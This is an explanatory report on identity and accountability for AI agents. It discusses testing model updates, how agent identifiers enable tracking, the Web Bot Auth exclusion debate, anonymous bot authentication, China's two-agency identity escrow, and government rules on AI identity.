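The company can judge a new version directly by giving it old invoices whose correct decisions it already knows. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that deployers treat a model update like an update to any other software they depend on. Automatic tests would block an update that failed the company's standards until someone had reviewed it. Blocking an update requires a provider that offers pinned versions, since a company can't hold back an update once the provider has switched an alias to the new version.

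A useful test may need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 3,800 invoices for each version if it used separate samples, or fewer if it gave both versions the same invoices. Some contracts also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either prohibited benchmarking or had broader clauses on competing products that might cover benchmarking. A private test on the company's own invoices seems less likely to cause a dispute than a published comparison.

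The same approach could help explain the original false payment. If the log contained everything the sub-agent had read, the investigator could run the invoice through the November update and the previous snapshot 100 times each, with the same settings and instructions. If the new version paid it 40 times and the old one twice, the update would be the likely cause. If both paid it about equally often, the investigator should look more closely at the instructions, the invoice's text and the servers that handled the original request.

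## Privacy, exclusion and control over who issues identities

The log that would help an investigator trace the false payment also shows what the company buys, from whom and how promptly it pays, which competitors would want to know. When an assistant runs most of a person's errands, the records it leaves wherever it identifies itself cover much of that person's life.

### How an identifier tracks its user

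Websites recognise returning visitors with cookies, small files stored in the browser, and advertisers use them to follow people from site to site. Chan and colleagues warn that services could use an agent's ID in the same way, even if the ID contains nothing about the agent's user. Suppose the finance manager has a personal assistant that looks up symptoms and books flights under one identifier. The health site doesn't know who is asking, but the airline needs a name for the ticket. If the two companies compare records, they can link the name to the symptoms.

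How much an identifier reveals depends largely on how long it lasts. Sub-agent 7's ID lasts 90 seconds and reveals almost nothing by itself. But its parent link, which would help an investigator find the orchestrator, could also let a supplier's website tell that a visitor this week and one last week came from the same source. A lasting identity is riskier still because it is meant to connect an agent's actions over years.

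Anyone who can recognise an agent can try to influence it. Chan and colleagues expect advertisers to try to make agents recommend their products, and political actors to try to sway users' votes through their agents. Services might also want IDs to include facts about users that correlate with fraud, and then refuse honest people who share a trait with fraudsters.

A deployer may keep a database that links each ID to a user account. Attackers could steal it, and an overreaching government could force the deployer to reveal who uses a particular agent. Some critics see agent IDs as a means of mass control. They argue that an issuer has to examine an agent's model, instructions and all its stored data to certify that it is safe. For a personal assistant, that data could include the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. If no court restrains the government, the issuer becomes a central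 point of surveillance. These critics would require IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments. A personal agent would show at most a user account and a model version, and a court could order further disclosure after a crime.

The argument is strongest against certificates that depend on an agent's full contents. A credential showing only that some verified person is responsible for the agent doesn't require anyone to read its conversations. A scammer could also abuse the proposed exemption by presenting the agents that make the scam calls as personal ones.

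### Who gets shut out

Even a voluntary ID can become hard to refuse. If agents that carry IDs deal mostly with each other, Chan and colleagues expect agents without IDs to be at a severe disadvantage, and their users may then have to accept the loss of privacy that comes with an ID.

The dispute over Web Bot Auth, the method for signing agents' web requests, is about this kind of exclusion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, accepts that aggressive bots can slow a site or take it offline, but objects that signatures would let sites block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". A site could admit only bots on an approved list and charge for a place on it. Journalists, archivists, small companies and makers of accessibility tools might not be able to pay.

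Engineers raised similar objections at the working group's meeting in Montreal. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), Daniel Gillmor described a bot run by Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, which wants to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or none. Gillmor feared that the effort would provide a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper doubted that sites need to know a bot's identity, since they care about its behaviour. One of the chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

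Thibault Meunier, who co-wrote the signature protocol, replied that its supporters also want bots to get fair access to the internet. Sites already block bots by network address, which can also block innocent users who share the address, and a signature lets an honest bot distinguish itself from other bots. Both sides could be right, depending on how sites treat unsigned requests. Signing only adds an option if sites keep treating those requests as they do now, but if sites start to reject them, every bot will need an identity that the site approves of.

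### Separate names and single facts

An agent is harder to track if it uses a different identifier at each service. Its software can compute each identifier from a secret key and the service's name. A bank then sees the same identifier on every visit and can still ban the agent, but an airline sees a different one, and neither can tell that the two belong to the same agent. They can still link the identifiers if the agent gives both of them the same email address or card number. Using separate identifiers also makes misbehaviour harder to report, because two services complaining about the same agent would identify it differently. The deployer could match the complaints if it kept the key, but others could then steal the key or demand that the deployer hand it over.

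Another defence, selective disclosure, lets an agent prove one fact from a credential and hide the rest. In a common method, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To show that it may pay up to $10,000, the invoice agent reveals that fact and its random number. The bank recomputes the hash and checks that it is in the signed list. The bank learns nothing about the manager's other permissions from the remaining hashes.

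However, the issuer's signature is the same each time, so it can serve as a tracking number. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness in the design of the European Union's digital identity wallet. EU law forbids issuers to track what people do with their credentials, but an issuer that colluded with a shop could still do so by recognising its own signature.

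With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show a bank that it holds a validly signed credential without revealing the signature or anything else in the credential. Each proof looks different, so services can't use the proofs to link an agent's visits, as Otsuka and colleagues explain.

### Bots that prove membership without a name

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply such proofs to the web. They accept that sites have a problem, citing reports that bots make up about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic and that more than half of the traffic Cloudflare sees is automated. But they don't want a government site to be able to block a bot that tracks law enforcement, or a housing site to block one that looks for discrimination. Their scheme works as follows:

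1. The bot's operator registers with an anchor, an organisation that checks operators against a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a payment of $100.
2. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement.
3. On its first visit to a site, the bot gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement. The proof contains a value tied to the site's name and the current period, so the site would notice if the bot used the same endorsement twice in that period. The value is different at other sites.
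4. The site, or a partner that handles this for it, issues a credential with a limit, such as 1,000 pages a day.
5. The bot uses the credential for its later requests. The site can enforce the limit but can't use the credential to link one visit to another.

The site therefore learns which anchor approved the bot, but not which of the anchor's customers is visiting. Under the limits in this example, a consumer group could check 1,000 prices a day without the shop recognising it. A company copying a million pages a day would need 1,000 endorsements, which would cost $100,000 in registration fees. If an anchor charged only $1 per registration, the total would be $1,000. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that cheap registration would let one bot obtain several credentials.

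The protection also depends on how many customers a bot could be confused with. If an anchor has 10,000 customers, each bot could be any of them. If sites demand 50 finely divided policies and the customers spread evenly among them, each bot could be any of only 200. A dishonest site that acts as its own anchor could use a different key for each customer and so recognise them all. A network address may also identify a bot.

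A site that uses this scheme can't ban one misbehaving bot by name, audit what it did or build a record of its conduct. That seems acceptable for reading public pages but not for payments, where the bank wants somebody to hold responsible. The draft is at an early stage and states that it has not had significant security analysis. The agenda for the July meeting (IETF, 2026) gave it 40 minutes, the same as the signature protocol.

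### China's split between two agencies

A paper by He and colleagues describes a system that aims to hide an agent's owner from every business but still let the state find the owner after a crime. In their method, called split-knowledge binding, two Chinese government agencies each hold half of the link between an agent and a person. The system was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, and the paper predates that and contains no usage data. The authors are not neutral. The first author heads a company with a share in the venture that runs the platform, and the others work for state institutions, most of which operate it.

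Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper in China wants to register an invoice agent:

1. The bookkeeper opens an application run by the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency. The application redirects to an identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which checks the bookkeeper's identity and face.
2. The ministry's service returns a reference number and confirms that the person is real. It doesn't pass on the name. The number is always the same for this person at the State Information Center, but any other organisation would receive a different one.
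3. The State Information Center gives the bookkeeper a pseudonymous identifier.
4. The bookkeeper installs a connector on their own computer. The agent creates a pair of keys, and the State Information Center signs a credential that links its public key to the bookkeeper's pseudonym.
5. The agent also gets an address that looks like an email address, from the body that runs China's internet domain names.
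6. When a service demands proof, the connector shows that the agent belongs to some verified person. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

| Holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and true identity | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | Reference number, pseudonym, agents' keys and addresses | True identity |
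| Domain name body | Agent's address, public key and location on the network | Any link to a person |
| Service that the agent uses | Agent's address and a record of its calls | Reference number and true identity |

If the agent defrauds a supplier, the supplier can't find out who owns it and has to persuade a legal authority to start a trace. The authority first requires the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then requires the ministry to reveal whose number it is. Only the authority can link the agent to its owner, because the center doesn't learn who the owner is and the ministry doesn't learn which agent is being traced.

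A company would instead prove its identity against the state's business register, but its agents would work the same way. If the invented company's 20 sub-agents used the orchestrator's connector, they would share its key, and tracing a payment would identify the company but not the sub-agent that made it.

### Who could still unmask the user

Someone who stole one agency's database could not match names to agents, which is an advantage over a single register. But no mathematical barrier prevents the two databases from being combined. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, including large numbers of people at once if its laws allow it. Policy and law require a valid legal order for each step of a trace, but no technical control enforces this. Nobody notifies the user, and although each agency may log its own step, no oversight body can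 currently combine the logs to see who was traced and why.

The separation may be weaker than it looks, because the Ministry of Public Security also runs China's police. A police investigator might therefore need only one organisation outside the ministry to cooperate.

The system also doesn't prevent cookie-style tracking. The owner's reference number is secret, but the agent's address is the same everywhere, so services can combine their records of one agent. They wouldn't have the owner's official name, but they could soon guess who owns an agent that books one household's appointments. The State Information Center can link all of a person's agents into one pseudonymous profile.

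Hiding the owner from businesses also weakens the earlier remedy for people with many agents, which was to ban the owner. A banned owner can return with a new agent that the service doesn't recognise. The State Information Center can cut off all of a person's agents when an authorised government agency asks, and services would reject those agents at their next verified call. He and colleagues have not settled which agencies may ask or how someone could appeal. A less drastic solution would be to give each service its own stable pseudonym for the owner, so that the service could ban the owner without learning the name or involving the state.

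Cryptography could restrain the state more firmly. In a threshold scheme, several parties hold shares of a key, and a trace is impossible unless enough of them take part, for example three out of five. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their design, but object that it would be hard to run nationally and that the state would probably choose the five parties anyway. The second objection has less force if a court, a bar association or a privacy regulator with real independence holds some of the shares.

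He and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs is justified where businesses threaten people's privacy more than the state does and courts credibly restrain the authority that can trace people. Where there are no such courts, they advise "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say whether China meets these conditions. Registration was voluntary when they wrote, but they expect the pressure to register to grow as more services require it.

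### What governments require

| Place | Duty or guidance | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI (August 2026) | None of the four; only the presence of an AI |
| EU | Mark AI-generated content (August 2026) | None of the four; only the content's origin in an AI |
| EU | Register and log high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | Provider and system |
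| China | Label generated content with metadata (September 2025) | System |
| China | File public generative AI services with the regulator (August 2023) | Provider and its service |
| China | Identity codes for agents (2026, guidance) | Agent |
| Singapore | Keep a registry of trusted agents (October 2025, guidance) | Agent |
| US | No federal law on AI identity | Nothing |

The disclosure rule in Article 50 of the EU AI Act protects people, so it would cover an agent that phones a supplier's accounts clerk but not sub-agent 7, which deals only with the payment service's software.

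The Act's logging and registration duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically and register most of them in an EU database, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list, so the invented company would probably be exempt from both duties. The Act comes closest to identifying an instance in its rules for remote biometric identification, which require a record of when each use began and ended.

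China's binding rules cover services and what they produce, but its new rules on agents are officially guidance. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) reports that regulators approved eight documents on connecting agents, which cover identity codes and identity management, among other things. The "digital ID cards" described in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) are therefore less compulsory than the name suggests.

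Singapore's guidance is the most specific about agents. In its addendum on agents, the country's Cyber Security Agency tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, authenticate them with short-lived tokens and forbid agents from passing privileges to each other without explicit authorisation. Singapore's broader framework for agents, published in January 2026, sets out principles for accountability and human oversight.

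In the United States, following NIST's work on agent identity is voluntary, and a federal memorandum on testing high-impact AI binds government agencies but not companies. Some states go further, including California, which requires machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content.

Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's disclosure rules may still break China's labelling rules. But a company could follow all of these rules and still not know which of its 20 sub-agents paid the false invoice.

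### Employer, cloud company, state or open registry

The employer is the natural issuer for the invoice agents because it controls the systems they use and can cancel an identity within minutes. It is less welcome as the issuer for an employee's own assistant, because it could see which services the assistant uses and switch off its identity on the employee's last day. A supplier that has never heard of the employer also has little reason to trust an identity it issues.

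Companies that carry traffic for many websites can vouch for agents more widely. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists the first outside products that the company classifies as signed agents, including ChatGPT agent and Browserbase. Cloudflare put its own browser service for agents in the same category. The company decides which agents count as signed while also selling a product for agents and protection against bots. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* describes Cloudflare's plan as an index of agents that the company itself will verify and approve as trusted.

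Cloudflare has since proposed a registry format that anyone can use. Each registry would list the web addresses where agents' keys can be found, and site owners could choose whose list to trust. Cloudflare says the signatures distinguish agents without identifying individual users. It has also moved closer to its critics on anonymity. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes its aim as proving "behavior without proving identity". An open format limits Cloudflare's control, but many site owners will probably keep the default list offered by the company that handles their traffic.

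A state can check legal identity better than a company can, and a court can use the state's records to identify a person who can be sued. But the state also gains more power than any other issuer would, because it can both trace people and shut off their agents. State credentials also don't automatically work abroad. Some researchers predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them, and that commerce between agents will split between these two groups of countries.

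Open registries could let several independent issuers compete, much as certificate authorities do for websites, but power could still become concentrated. At the Montreal meeting, Mark Nottingham warned that bots' reputations build up over time, which could favour a few established ones. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a small number of credentials, which is convenient but favours large issuers. As a partial remedy, they suggest that a bot could prove it has an endorsement from one of a group of equivalent anchors without revealing which, so that a site couldn't favour the largest.

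The issuers differ most in what happens to an operator they refuse. An operator rejected by an employer loses access only to that company's systems. Rejection by a large traffic company could cut the operator off from thousands of websites, and rejection by a state could cut it off from every service that demands the state's credential. An operator rejected by one open registry can apply to another, but this helps only if the sites it needs also accept the second registry.
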